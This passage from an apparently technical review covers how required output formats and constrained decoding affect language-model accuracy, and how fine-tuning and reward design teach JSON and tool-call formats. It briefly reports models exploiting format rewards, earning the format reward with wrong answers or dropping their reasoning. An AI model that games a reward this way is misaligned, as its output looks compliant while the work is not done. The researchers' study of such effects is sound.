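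Scoring counted a correct answer even if its format was broken. On the mathematics problems, the first scoring program missed many correct answers inside markup and gave an average accuracy loss of 10.1 points. When a language model instead judged whether each answer was mathematically equivalent to the reference, the loss fell to 6.6 points, so more than a third of the apparent loss had come from the scoring.

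The six open models, tested on three tasks with four formats and two kinds of decoding, give 144 comparisons with free-form answers. Requiring a format significantly lowered accuracy in 72 of these comparisons and raised it in 4. At the 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about seven significant differences. Losses were most common in mathematics (40 of 48 comparisons), less common on the logic puzzles (26 of 48) and rare on the science questions (6 of 48).

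The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent and the change in percentage points, averaged over tasks, formats and prompts. For Claude and Grok, constrained decoding was available only for JSON.

| Model | Free-form accuracy | Format asked for | Format enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
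| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 |

With prompts that included both the grammar and examples, Lee and colleagues estimated that the open models lost an average of about 3.9 points of accuracy to the prompt and 1.6 to the decoder. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with any significant effect, 36 had one with the prompt alone. Better grammar-aligned decoding could therefore recover only a small part of the average loss, but the decoder's share was much larger in some combinations. With JSON on the mathematics problems, turning on the decoder's mask increased the loss from 9.1 to 15.6 points for Qwen3 8B and from 11.9 to 22.8 for SmolLM3.

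Three of the four closed models lost no accuracy on average when the format was only requested. Under constrained decoding, the exception was GPT-5.4 nano, which handled JSON but did far worse in the other formats. Its accuracy on mathematics fell by 59.4 points in XML and 28.7 in LaTeX, and it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating. With the same XML prompt and decoding constraint, the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% and GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5%. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 nano on constrained JSON and that the skill didn't carry over to other grammars. Because the models are closed, outsiders can't check this, or tell whether the models' general resistance to accuracy loss comes from training on formats, other training or scale.

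Requiring a format can hurt writing quality as well as reasoning. When five models had to answer open-ended writing tasks in LaTeX, the quality scores a judge model gave them fell by 4.8 to 15.7 points. The scores stayed about as low after the researchers stripped out the markup, so the LaTeX commands alone don't explain the drop.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* reports the opposite split for three open models on 200 GSM8K problems. Asking for JSON raised accuracy by 4.2 points for Qwen3 8B and 5.7 for gpt-oss-20b, but lowered it by 3.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. Enforcing the JSON grammar during decoding lowered accuracy by a further 1.2, 4.4 and 25.3 points, respectively. Only Llama 3.1 8B showed the large drop from enforcement. Lee and colleagues did not test that model, and their problems were much harder. Both sets of results can be right if the effect of enforcement varies this much between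 models.

The first run of that experiment also gave a false measurement of the accuracy lost by requiring a format. It measured Qwen3 8B's free-form accuracy as 27.2%, although the model normally solves about 92% of these problems. Thinking mode, in which the model writes long reasoning before it answers, had been left on, and most answers hit the token limit before reaching a result.

Nguyen and colleagues, who tested open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, also trace the loss mainly to the prompt. With the same prompt and expected format, constrained decoding matched or beat ordinary decoding, though their strict scoring explains much of the gain. Gemma 2 9B rose from 0% to 86.7% on GSM8K, but only 0.2% of its JSON answers had parsed under ordinary decoding. Some gains came from building more information about the answer into the grammar. In a task where the model gives the last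 letters of four names, restricting the answer to exactly four letters raised Llama 3 8B from 53.6% to 71.0%, while enforcing JSON alone added nothing.

### Reasoning first, formatting second

If accuracy drops because the model reasons and formats in the same text, the loss should shrink when it reasons first and formats afterward. In the two-pass method, the model answers a prompt that doesn't mention any format, then rewrites its answer in the required format in a second call. Lee and colleagues found that this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of open model, task and format and worsened it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Turning on thinking mode in a single call raised accuracy by 9.2 points on average but lowered it in 11 combinations.

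Only part of that improvement comes from recovering accuracy lost to the format requirement. On the science questions, four of the six models scored 4 to 8 points higher after the second pass than with free-form answers alone. Copying an answer into a new format can't make it more correct, so the second pass must have changed some answers or made them easier for the scoring program to find.

Answer length may help explain why the order matters. Across roughly 110,000 pairs, 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than the free-form answers to the same questions, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Formatting turned correct answers into wrong ones least often when the length hardly changed, and more than 40% of the time when it shrank or grew the most. The pattern was nearly the same with and without a mask, so the request for JSON apparently leads the model to cut or rearrange its working.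 In thinking mode, the hidden reasoning stayed about as long whatever the format, and less than 3% of its sentences mentioned formatting, so the model had done most of its reasoning before the format could interfere.

A draft also makes the mask less disruptive. In an example from Reddy and colleagues, a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 with its output limited to one answer field. Constrained decoding returned 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, while a model that first wrote a free draft returned the correct answer, 14. With the draft in its context, the model gives more probability to the opening brace and the field name, which raises the feasible mass before the mask applies. Over six models and four data sets, drafting first raised the average share of valid and correct answers from 32.9% to 43.5%. In the equation example, the draft was also the only place the model could work the problem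 out, so the case doesn't show how much of the benefit came from a higher feasible mass.

Rules about wording have a similar effect, even when no formal grammar restricts the output. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, asked models to explain a topic without using commas, or without the word "the". Judges rated the answers of seven instruction-tuned models as 17% to 48% less comprehensive than unrestricted ones. Base versions of three of the models showed no consistent loss, which suggests that instruction tuning had made thorough answers depend on a familiar style. When the models wrote freely and then rewrote the text to follow the rule, they kept 59% to 96% of the original length, compared with 13% to 52% when they followed the rule from the start.

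A second call roughly doubles the number of tokens, but other ways to separate the steps use fewer. Nguyen and colleagues let the model reason freely and switched the grammar on when it was about to end its answer, which added fewer than 15 tokens. With grammars enforced in both cases, Qwen3 1.7B solved 75.8% of the GSM8K problems this way and 63.4% when it reasoned inside a JSON field. A reasoning field may be enough in other settings. The logical inference system in *Prove What You Can* (2026) wrote free-text reasoning before each structured answer. Its accuracy was within 0.1 points of a simpler two-field baseline on one data set and 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on the others.

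### Spare capacity as a rival explanation

Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that how much accuracy a model loses to a required format depends on how much capacity it has left after solving the problem. Keeping track of brackets, field order and quotation marks uses the same token-by-token process as reasoning. On this account, a model with spare capacity can handle the extra work, while one near its limit starts to drop steps or make mistakes. Even models that usually keep their accuracy under a required format would then lose some on hard enough problems.

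The main tests used 100 of the hardest problems from the MATH benchmark and four closed models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The two GPT models date from 2024, and much of the evidence for the theory comes from them. Fan's JSON prompt was 1,774 characters long and required a restatement of the problem, lists of known and unknown values, a strategy and checked steps, among other things. A prompt that long might hurt accuracy by itself, so Fan wrote a control prompt requiring the same content in labelled prose.

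| Model | Short prompt, free-form | Detailed prose | Heavy JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

On easy GSM8K problems, none of the formats changed accuracy significantly. On hard ones, larger schemas lowered accuracy more. GPT-4o-mini scored 58.3% with one reasoning field and one answer field, 47.1% with a list of steps, and 36.3% with the full schema. GPT-4o fell to 17.0% with a schema that had only an answer field, because it left no room to work through the problem.

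Haiku's large drop in accuracy was mostly due to the token limit. A 2,048-token limit cut off 49% of its heavy JSON answers. Raising the limit to 8,192 brought accuracy up to 84.0%, above the score for detailed prose, so Haiku gives little evidence that syntax competes with reasoning. GPT-4o-mini gives better evidence, because none of its answers hit the limit and quadrupling the limit barely helped.

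The evidence for strong models is weaker. Sonnet first scored about 90% with the heavy schema, but it scored 60% and 63% when Fan reran it, while its results in the other conditions held steady. Fan attributes the drop to changes in how Anthropic served the model. But if the later scores were the reliable ones, Sonnet would be as vulnerable as Haiku, and the contrast that the theory depends on would disappear. For the stronger Opus 4.7, JSON lowered accuracy on 133 competition problems from 96.2% to 91.0%, a net loss of seven problems that isn't statistically significant. Newer models have overtaken Opus 4.7. Fan did not test grammar masks on any model.

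### Claude Haiku in both papers

The two papers' results seem to conflict most for Claude Haiku 4.5, which gained slightly from formats in Lee and colleagues' tests but lost 36 points in Fan's. The difference comes almost entirely from the size of the schema and the token limit. Lee and colleagues used small schemas and a limit of 8,192 tokens. When Fan used a small schema, Haiku also did slightly better than in free form, scoring 90.3% against 86.0%.

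Both papers find that asking for a format can lower accuracy even when no mask enforces the format, that some models lose little accuracy, and that reasoning before formatting recovers most of what is lost. They differ on why some models are less affected. Lee and colleagues leave open whether the cause is training or scale, while Fan attributes it to headroom on the task.

The results of Lee and colleagues fit a simple version of the capacity theory poorly. Fan suggests that requiring a format does not reduce accuracy where a model solves more than 90% of problems in free form. OLMo 3.1 32B solved 91.4% of the mathematics problems in free form but lost 4 to 5 points in all four formats without a mask, whereas Haiku, at 91.8%, gained about 1. On the science questions, Haiku solved only 60.1% and should have had little spare capacity, yet it lost nothing. Fan could reply that free-form accuracy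 is a poor measure of capacity, since Sonnet and Haiku had similar scores on the hard problems but Haiku needed about seven times as many tokens. That reply makes the theory harder to test unless researchers choose a measure of capacity beforehand.

To separate these explanations, researchers could choose problems for each model so that every model, open or closed, solves about 60% in free form and uses a similar number of tokens. They would then give all the models the same small and large schemas, set a token limit that no answer reaches, and run each prompt with and without a mask. If the cause is headroom, the models should lose similar amounts of accuracy, and more with the large schema. If the cause is training on formats, the models that have had it should lose less.

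### Choosing between prompting, constrained decoding and fine-tuning

Most of this evidence comes from problems that need several steps of reasoning. Lee and colleagues expect smaller effects for simple extraction, so the company with the ticket tagger may lose little accuracy by requiring a format. It could reasonably start with a small schema in the prompt, a reasoning field before the answer if the task needs one, and a generous token limit. Comparing the results with free-form answers on a few hundred of its own tickets would show whether the format reduces accuracy enough to matter.

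Constrained decoding is worth adding when a malformed answer is useless. Across the open models that Lee and colleagues tested, it raised validity from 55.7% to 92.2% and lowered task accuracy from 57.3% to 55.7%. At least 47.9% of the constrained answers must therefore have been both valid and correct, whereas without the constraint the share could have been anywhere between 13.0% and 55.7%. The company should still measure the loss of accuracy on its own model, because Llama 3.1 8B lost 25 points. The prompt should describe the format even when the decoder enforces it, and the grammar should allow every form of answer that the company would accept. A company that uses a hosted model may have less choice. *Prove What You Can* points out that constrained decoding needs control over the model's next-token probabilities, which hosted services don't give. Several of these services do enforce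 a JSON schema themselves.

Fine-tuning makes most sense for a fixed format used at high volume, where a long prompt or a second call would add cost to every request. Training on examples in the format makes the model more likely to produce the right braces and field names, so the mask has less to correct. The model may still reason less well inside the format, so accuracy should be measured separately after training. GPT-5.4 nano's trouble with XML is a reason to test every format the company plans to use, even if the model has learned to handle JSON without losing accuracy.

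## Training a model to produce valid structured output

A company can teach its ticket tagger the format by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), if it has examples of correct tags, or by reinforcement learning, because a program can check whether the output is in the right format. Several studies report that reinforcement learning works better, but most of them also changed things other than the training method.

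### Learning from the model's own answers

*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, to put its final answer in a LaTeX box with valid mathematical notation inside. Offline SFT trained the model on worked reference solutions. Online SFT sampled answers from the model throughout training and fine-tuned it only on those with the right format, whether or not the answer was correct. The other two runs used GRPO, one with a reward for format and one with a reward for correctness. Each run lasted 100 steps.

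The table shows MATH-500 results as percentages. The last column is the second figure divided by the first. This assumes that every malformed answer was counted as wrong.

| Training | Well-formed | Correct | Correct among well-formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3 | 61.7 | 70.7 |
| Offline SFT | 88.7 | 51.3 | 57.8 |
| Online SFT | 95.0 | 71.3 | 75.1 |
| GRPO, format reward | 96.3 | 70.1 | 72.8 |
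| GRPO, correctness reward | 95.0 | 74.0 | 77.9 |

Offline SFT hardly improved the format and made the model much worse at mathematics. Online SFT used the same kind of loss but performed as well as GRPO. The large difference in this experiment was therefore between training on text from another source and training on text the model had just written, not between SFT and reinforcement learning as such. Offline SFT may have done worse because the reference solutions taught the model a different way of solving problems as well as how to box its answer. The evidence comes from one model and one very simple format.

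In *MEM1*, Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent that searches Wikipedia to answer several questions at once and keeps its notes in a short memory that it regularly rewrites. The agent earns one point per correct answer. With two questions, the version trained by reinforcement learning averaged 0.709 points and the SFT version 0.433. With six, the scores were 1.63 and 0.088. This comparison has the same confound as the previous one, because the SFT examples came from GPT-4o and were therefore off-policy. The scoring program also gives the whole response zero if the number of answers doesn't match the number of questions, so the SFT version's low score with six questions may partly come from giving the wrong number of answers.

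### A reward for partly valid JSON

Training a model on its own valid answers works only if it produces some, and for difficult schemas it may produce very few. In *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.2 3B passed only 8.4% of the tests that required placing a string full of special characters correctly inside a JSON object. If every test were equally hard, about half of all groups of eight answers to the same test would contain no valid answer ($0.916^8 \approx 0.50$). The share would be higher if difficulty varied. A pass/fail reward gives no training signal for such groups, which is why researchers call it sparse.

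Lu and colleagues couldn't easily fall back on SFT either. They tried automatic JSON generators and prompted models, and neither produced enough JSON that fitted the complex schemas. They turned to reinforcement learning with a validator that gives partial credit. Its score is the share of tokens in the output that are correct. Consider the tag with a missing comma:

`{"category": "billing" "reason": "charged twice"}`

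A pass/fail check scores a tag with a parsing error as zero. A finer-grained validator gives credit for the part before the error, splits the text where parsing failed, pads it with control characters, and checks the rest, so most of the tag still counts toward the score.

The training procedure samples $K$ answers to a prompt and compares each answer's score with the average of the others:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

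Suppose four broken answers score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the average of the other three, which gives +0.4, 0, 0 and −0.4, so training favours the answer that came closest to being valid. Under pass/fail scoring, all four would get zero. Lu and colleagues add a second advantage from a learned reward model, which they keep training alongside the policy. They update the policy with PPO.

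The share of correct tokens is an imperfect measure of validity. An object with a long text field can score high even if one error elsewhere makes the whole object useless to the receiving program. Lu and colleagues used this score only in training and judged the finished models on whether their entire output was valid.

The other addition, Thoughts of Structure, gives the model a place to reason. During training the model writes JSON5, an extension of JSON that allows comments, and explains each field before filling it in. For the ticket, the output might look like this:

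```
{
  // the customer disputes a charge, so this is billing
  "category": "billing",
  // no more than eight words
  "reason": "charged after cancelling the subscription"
}
```

The validator ignores the comments. An ordinary JSON parser rejects them, so a company using this method would have to remove them before parsing the output.

### SchemaBench

Lu and colleagues built SchemaBench to supply both the training prompts and the test. They collected 108,528 schema files from GitHub and a public schema store. Many schemas refer to other files, so they merged in the referenced content and dropped schemas whose references they couldn't reach, which left 46,280. They then removed 5,574 invalid schemas and divided the remaining 40,706 into 36,960 for training and 3,746 for testing. These schemas are much harder than the ticket schema, averaging almost 36,000 characters and nearly 17 levels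 of nesting.

In the main tests, the model receives a schema and must write an object that fits it. Some tests use the schema unchanged. Others add a rule in a field's description, such as requiring the value to be a strong password or a given phrase in base64, an encoding that turns data into plain letters and digits. The rest contain the special-character strings described above. In another set of tests, the model must solve familiar reasoning problems and return a JSON object with a field for its thoughts followed by a field for the answer.

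On a subset of the tests, 8% of GPT-4o's answers failed to parse and 13% broke the schema. Answers from small open models failed to parse more often, at 23% for Llama 3.2 3B and 36% for MiniCPM-3 4B. About 5% of each model's answers broke a pattern, which is a rule for how a string must be spelled. On the full test, GPT-4o passed 84.5% of the plain schemas but 37.1% of the special-character tests, and averaged 61.1%. Much stronger models have since appeared, so these figures are most useful as a baseline for the training results.

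### SFT and reinforcement learning on SchemaBench

The table shows the scores of two Llama models before and after training, in per cent. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and ARC-Challenge contains school science questions. BFCL-Live, part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, tests tool calls. Lu and colleagues adapted it to use JSON schemas.

| Model | Schema tests | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | BFCL-Live |
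|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 95.9 | 85.6 | 71.8 | 85.0 | 24.1 |
| with SFT | 60.6 | 89.5 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 84.6 | 52.7 |
| with RL | 79.7 | 90.9 | 88.0 | 70.7 | 84.8 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.5 | 81.0 | 35.4 | 62.4 | 79.3 | 35.7 |
| with SFT | 56.5 | 82.9 | 44.4 | 61.5 | 78.4 | 64.1 |
| with RL | 72.5 | 84.2 | 43.2 | 58.0 | 78.2 | 57.0 |

Reinforcement learning produced valid JSON more often than SFT at both model sizes, by 16 to 19 points. Lu and colleagues also conclude that it preserves general ability better, and the 8B model's results support this. SFT lowered that model's MATH-500 score by 22 points and its MMLU score by 5, while reinforcement learning raised its MATH-500 score and lowered its MMLU score by 1.

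The 3B model, by contrast, did worse with reinforcement learning than with SFT on both MMLU and tool calling. Its MMLU score fell by 4.4 points rather than 0.9, and its tool calls were 7 points less accurate. Some of the difference in tool calls may come from the data, because the SFT mixture included 50,000 examples from tool-calling data sets, while the reinforcement learning used only SchemaBench prompts. But the 8B model's training data differed in the same way, and that model still did better with reinforcement learning.

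The SFT mixture also affects how much general ability a model retains. The mixture contained 62,000 examples from existing data sets, including the tool calls. When Lu and colleagues left these examples out, the 8B model's MMLU score after SFT was 58.9% instead of 67.0%. This 8-point difference is twice the difference between the full SFT mixture and reinforcement learning. A company whose model loses general ability after SFT could reasonably try changing the examples before changing the method.

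Reinforcement learning also had an extra technique in the comparison, since Lu and colleagues describe the reasoning comments, called Thoughts of Structure, only as part of that training. In a shorter experiment on the 3B model, plain reinforcement learning with a pass/fail verifier raised the schema score from 28.5% to 31.2%. Adding the finer validator, which gives partial credit, raised it to 35.6%, while adding Thoughts of Structure instead raised it to 44.9%. The comments contributed about three times as much as partial credit. Nobody has shown how well SFT would do on examples with the same comments.

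The MATH-500 figures need particular caution. Llama 3.1 8B starts at 85.6%, which is odd because GPT-4o, a stronger model, scored 41.4% on the same test. The schema also requires a numeric answer, but the answers to many MATH problems are algebraic expressions or intervals. A model that obeyed the schema could not have answered those correctly, which makes scores above 85% even harder to explain. The fall to 63.8% under SFT may be real, but it is weaker evidence of forgetting than the MMLU results. In the tool-call results, the rows for two different models are identical in every column, which also suggests carelessness.

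### Two pipelines that combine the methods

Other developers use both methods but disagree about which should come first. In *Think Inside the JSON*, Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova (2025) put reinforcement learning first. They wanted a small model that could turn old manufacturing records into structured data, in an industry where a missing field can violate regulations. They had Qwen models create schemas, fill them in and rewrite the contents as messy documents with added filler. They then gave a 32-billion-parameter model based on DeepSeek-R1 each document with its blank and completed schemas, and had it write out the reasoning that led from the blank schema to the completed one.

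The model they trained was the 1.5-billion-parameter base version of Qwen 2.5. It went through GRPO on 20,000 examples, which took about 20 hours on eight H100 processors, and then SFT on 10,000 examples with reasoning, which took 3 hours on a single A100. The GRPO stage used two rewards. A pass/fail reward checked whether the reasoning and the answer stood inside the right tags. The other compared the JSON with the reference:

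$$r = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{matching fields}}{\text{fields in either object}} + \frac{\text{smaller size}}{\text{larger size}}\right).$$

Output that doesn't parse scores zero. The second term is generous, since a tag with both of the right fields and the right size scores 0.5 even when both values are wrong.

In a test of 6,500 documents, Agarwal and colleagues' finished model matched 62.4% of fields on average, compared with 42.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 41.4% for the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Only 0.27% of the finished model's output was extraneous or malformed, against about 11% for the other two. This shows that a small model can learn a narrow extraction task well, but not that the pipeline is a good one, because only the finished model had been trained for the task. The team also didn't report results after each stage, so supervised fine-tuning may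 account for most of the improvement.

Wang, Zhou and Ding (2026), in *FMBench*, ran SFT before GRPO and tested the stages separately. Their models had to reorganise documents in Markdown according to a specification, without changing the content. The benchmark has 800 documents for training and 300 for testing. The SFT stage used LoRA at rank 8 for one pass through the data, and the GRPO stage sampled four answers per prompt. Each cell below gives the content score, then the structure score.

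| Model | Start | SFT | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPangu 1B | 0.9300 / 0.9535 | 0.9601 / 0.9602 | 0.9308 / 0.9528 | 0.9482 / 0.9603 |
| OpenPangu 7B | 0.9318 / 0.9712 | 0.9481 / 0.9705 | 0.9319 / 0.9717 | 0.9466 / 0.9710 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.9395 / 0.9652 | 0.9480 / 0.9660 | 0.9409 / 0.9644 | 0.9467 / 0.9652 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.9347 / 0.9700 | 0.9477 / 0.9704 | 0.9346 / 0.9693 | 0.9507 / 0.9708 |

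In Wang and colleagues' tests, adding GRPO after SFT changed the structure score by less than 0.001 in every model, and lowered it in Qwen3 1.7B. This hardly supports their conclusion that GRPO adds structural reliability when it follows SFT. SFT alone gave the best content score in three of the four models.

The structure score is a poor measure of Markdown. A language model summarises the output and the reference, and a program then compares the two summaries with BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. A broken table or an unclosed code fence would barely affect a summary. GRPO used this score as its reward, which may explain why it achieved so little. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores within a group, so a random difference of 0.001 produces an advantage as large as one from a real pass or fail. Wang and colleagues suggest replacing the score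 with executable checks, such as whether fences are balanced and table columns are consistent.

### Adding a format reward to a correctness reward

Most training of this kind has a further purpose, such as solving problems or answering questions, so developers have to decide whether to reward the format separately. Let $C$ be 1 for a correct answer and $F$ be 1 for a well-formed one, with each 0 otherwise. The reward is usually either $C + F$ or $CF$. With $CF$, a badly formatted answer gets no reward even if it is correct.

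| Answer | $C + F$ | $C \times F$ |
|---|---|---|
| Right and well-formed | 2 | 1 |
| Right but malformed | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong but well-formed | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and malformed | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding format alone can achieve much of the accuracy gain of a correctness reward. When Xin and colleagues rewarded only a validly boxed answer, average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose about as fast as with a correctness reward for the first 15 or so steps, which accounted for some 85% of the total improvement. Accuracy then stalled under the format reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 36.6% to 51.6% with the format reward and to 53.0% with the correctness reward. The gap was larger for a model derived from Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 18.7% to 30.4% with the format reward and to 38.7% with the correctness reward.

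In the MATH-500 table above, the format reward raised the share of well-formed answers by 9 points and the share of correct answers by 8, but accuracy among well-formed answers rose by only 2 points. Most of the gain in correct answers therefore probably came from problems that the model could already solve but had answered in the wrong format. Once nearly all answers were well-formed, the reward could produce no further improvement.

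The same logic explains why a format reward sometimes has no effect. *Video-ToC* (Tan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to answer questions about videos, using SFT on 1,000 examples and then GRPO. Adding a format reward to the GRPO stage changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points on three benchmarks, and all the answers had the right format with or without it. A bonus that every answer earns cancels out when GRPO computes advantages. The correctness reward alone also enforced the format, because the scoring program could give zero to a correct answer outside the tags. *TPRU* (2026), which trained a 7-billion-parameter model on images, found only a marginal loss without a format reward.

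In MEM1, adding a format reward lowered the score on the two-question task from 0.709 to 0.466. Here too, the correctness reward already gave zero for mismatched tags, so training favored the correct format even without the extra reward. But the agent started from a base model with no SFT, and early in training only about 55% of its actions were valid. The format reward was a penalty of −1 for each violation, and each violation also ended the turn.

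A penalty like this discourages searching. Suppose the agent would score $S$ on average by answering now, and another search would add $g$ but carries a probability $q$ of a format error. Assume that after an error the agent earns nothing more. On average the search pays only if

$$g > \frac{q(1+S)}{1-q} \;\text{ with the penalty,} \qquad g > \frac{qS}{1-q} \;\text{ without it.}$$

With $q = 0.45$, as in early training, and $S = 0.1$, the search has to add 0.90 points with the penalty but only 0.08 without it. A single search is unlikely to add 0.90 points on a task with a maximum of 2, so training would favour short runs with few searches before the agent had learned how useful searching is. The results are consistent with this. The penalised agent learned faster at first and ended with shorter outputs, which peaked at an average of 515 tokens, against 640 for the agent trained without the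 penalty. That agent also searched less for a time while its format improved, but it began searching more again after about 200 steps. Zhou, Qu and colleagues similarly suggest that the format reward limited exploration, though they compared only one training run of each kind.

*Agent World Model* (2026) found the opposite with agents that call tools. With a reward for correct format at each step, errors soon became rare. Without it, more than 20% of actions still had format errors after 50 training steps, and the agents completed fewer than 40% of their tasks. The number of turns may explain the difference, since these agents could take up to 20, whereas MEM1's could take 6 on the two-question task. If each turn had an independent 20% chance of a format error, 26% of six-turn runs would be free of errors but only 1% of twenty-turn runs, so agents with many turns would rarely earn a reward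 for the final outcome. The shorter training, at most 96 steps, may also explain the difference. In MEM1, the format reward was ahead early on, and its disadvantage appeared only later, in a run of more than 250 steps. This second explanation is less certain because the steps in the two studies differ in size.

When the required format includes reasoning, a format reward can preserve that reasoning as well as correct syntax. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) trained a model to compare answers by reasoning in a set structure before giving a verdict. Without the format reward, the model tended to skip the reasoning, because a verdict can be right without it and the correctness reward alone did not require it. Agreement with the reference judgments fell from 49.7% to 42.9% on one benchmark and from 79.7% to 77.9% on another, but rose by 2 to 3 points on two more.

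Advice also conflicts on whether to add the format and correctness rewards or multiply them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a model that earned the format reward while getting the problems wrong, and recommends multiplying. *PrAg-PO* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, found that simple added rewards often worked best. The better choice depends largely on how often the model gets the answer right. Suppose all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong and four are well-formed. Adding gives the well-formed answers an advantage of +1 and the others −1, while multiplying gives all eight zero. Adding can therefore teach a format before the model has solved anything. It also makes the model more likely to write well-formed wrong answers, and if the quickest way to produce them is to leave out the working, the model may lose the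 reasoning it needs later.

### Strict and partial credit

Paprunia, Kharidia and Doshi (2025), in *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning*, found that strict penalties worked better than soft ones when training small models to make tool calls. The models often wrote a correct call and then added a phrase such as "This is the correct tool call". They kept doing this when extra text incurred a small deduction, but soon stopped when any extra text reduced the whole reward to zero. The paper reports that soft penalties also led to arbitrary argument values and surplus calls, but gives no figures for the soft-penalty runs.

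The reason is probably that GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. The reward gives 0.125 for valid JSON, up to 0.375 for the right tools and up to 0.5 for the right arguments, so a valid call with the right tool and two of three arguments correct earns 0.83. If extra text lowered the reward by 0.1, the call would still earn 0.73. In a group that averaged 0.5, training would then make the whole answer more likely, including the extra text. Reducing the reward to zero makes such an answer less likely, however good the call is.

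This reward is strict only about validity and extra text, and it gives partial credit for the content of the call. So it doesn't contradict the SchemaBench results, where partial credit for broken JSON helped. Before training, Paprunia and colleagues' models already wrote valid JSON in 73% to 100% of cases, so nearly every group would have contained some answers that could earn a reward. All three models reached 100% validity after training. Getting the calls right was harder, with overall accuracy rising from 6.1% to 71.1% in Qwen 2.5 3B but only from 1.0% to 22.0% in Llama 3.2 3B. The strict rule corrected a habit that these models could easily drop, whereas the SchemaBench models had to learn something they could seldom do, and a strict rule would have left many of their groups with no rewards to learn from.

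Strict limits on extra text can also harm training. *PrAg-PO* describes a format reward that allowed fewer than 70 characters after the final boxed answer, to stop the model from ending in gibberish. With this reward, training collapsed early and performance dropped substantially.

The company with the ticket tagger can check which case it is in before training by sampling eight answers per ticket from the starting model and counting the tickets on which all eight get the same score under a strict rule. If there are few such tickets, the strict rule leaves enough to learn from. If all eight answers fail on most tickets, the company could give partial credit for broken JSON or start with SFT on a small set of valid tags.

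## Tool calls when the interface differs from the one trained on

Most of the training experiments so far tested models on the kind of output they were trained to produce. Companies also change formats after training, especially the definitions of the tools a model can call. A tool call is a structured output that a program carries out. In *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a method for training tool-calling models, each tool definition has a name, a description and an argument schema.

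Suppose the company with the ticket tagger also lets a model change orders, and a customer wants order 1042 sent by express. With a tool called `modify_order`, the call would be:

`{"name": "modify_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "1042", "shipping": "express"}}`

An engineer who wants a single entry point could merge this tool with others:

`{"name": "execute", "arguments": {"operation": "modify_order", "modify_order::order_id": "1042", "modify_order::shipping": "express"}}`

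Another engineer might want a transaction, in which nothing happens until the last call:

```
begin_modify_order()        (returns the handle "t7")
set_modify_order_order_id(txn_id="t7", order_id="1042")
set_modify_order_shipping(txn_id="t7", shipping="express")
commit_modify_order(txn_id="t7")
```

All three versions leave the order in the same state, and the prompt would define whichever tools are in use. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "schema bias" for systematic differences in success between such interfaces when the tasks, possible actions and end states stay the same.

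### Nine ways to rewrite an interface

Liu and colleagues wrote tools for 12 domains, such as thermostats, car navigation and calendars, with 168 operations in total. Each of their 2,748 tasks is a single request that needs one to six operations. They then applied nine rewriting operators to the tools.

| Operator | Change to the tools |
|---|---|
| Merge | puts several tools behind one, with a field that selects the operation |
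| Split | makes a separate tool for each value or number range of an argument |
| Nest arguments | moves arguments into an inner object |
| Rename | adds a prefix to each tool name or replaces it with a code such as `fn_1748c5` |
| Strip descriptions | deletes the explanatory text |
| Reorder arguments | lists the same arguments in another order |
| Transaction | needs separate calls to open, fill in and commit an action |
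| Reference resolution | needs an earlier call that turns a value into a handle |
| Schema discovery | hides the argument names until the model asks for them |

Applying these operators in different ways produced 31 new interfaces. For each one, a program translates the model's calls back into the original operations. To check that each interface was equivalent to the original, the team rewrote every task's reference solution as calls in the new interface, ran them, and confirmed that the program recovered the same operations and reached the same end state. About 50,000 checks exposed three mistakes in the rewriting code, all before any model was tested.

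A model succeeds at a task only if the operations it carries out match the reference exactly. If a call doesn't conform to the current interface, the environment rejects it with an error, and the model can try again.

### Which changes lower success

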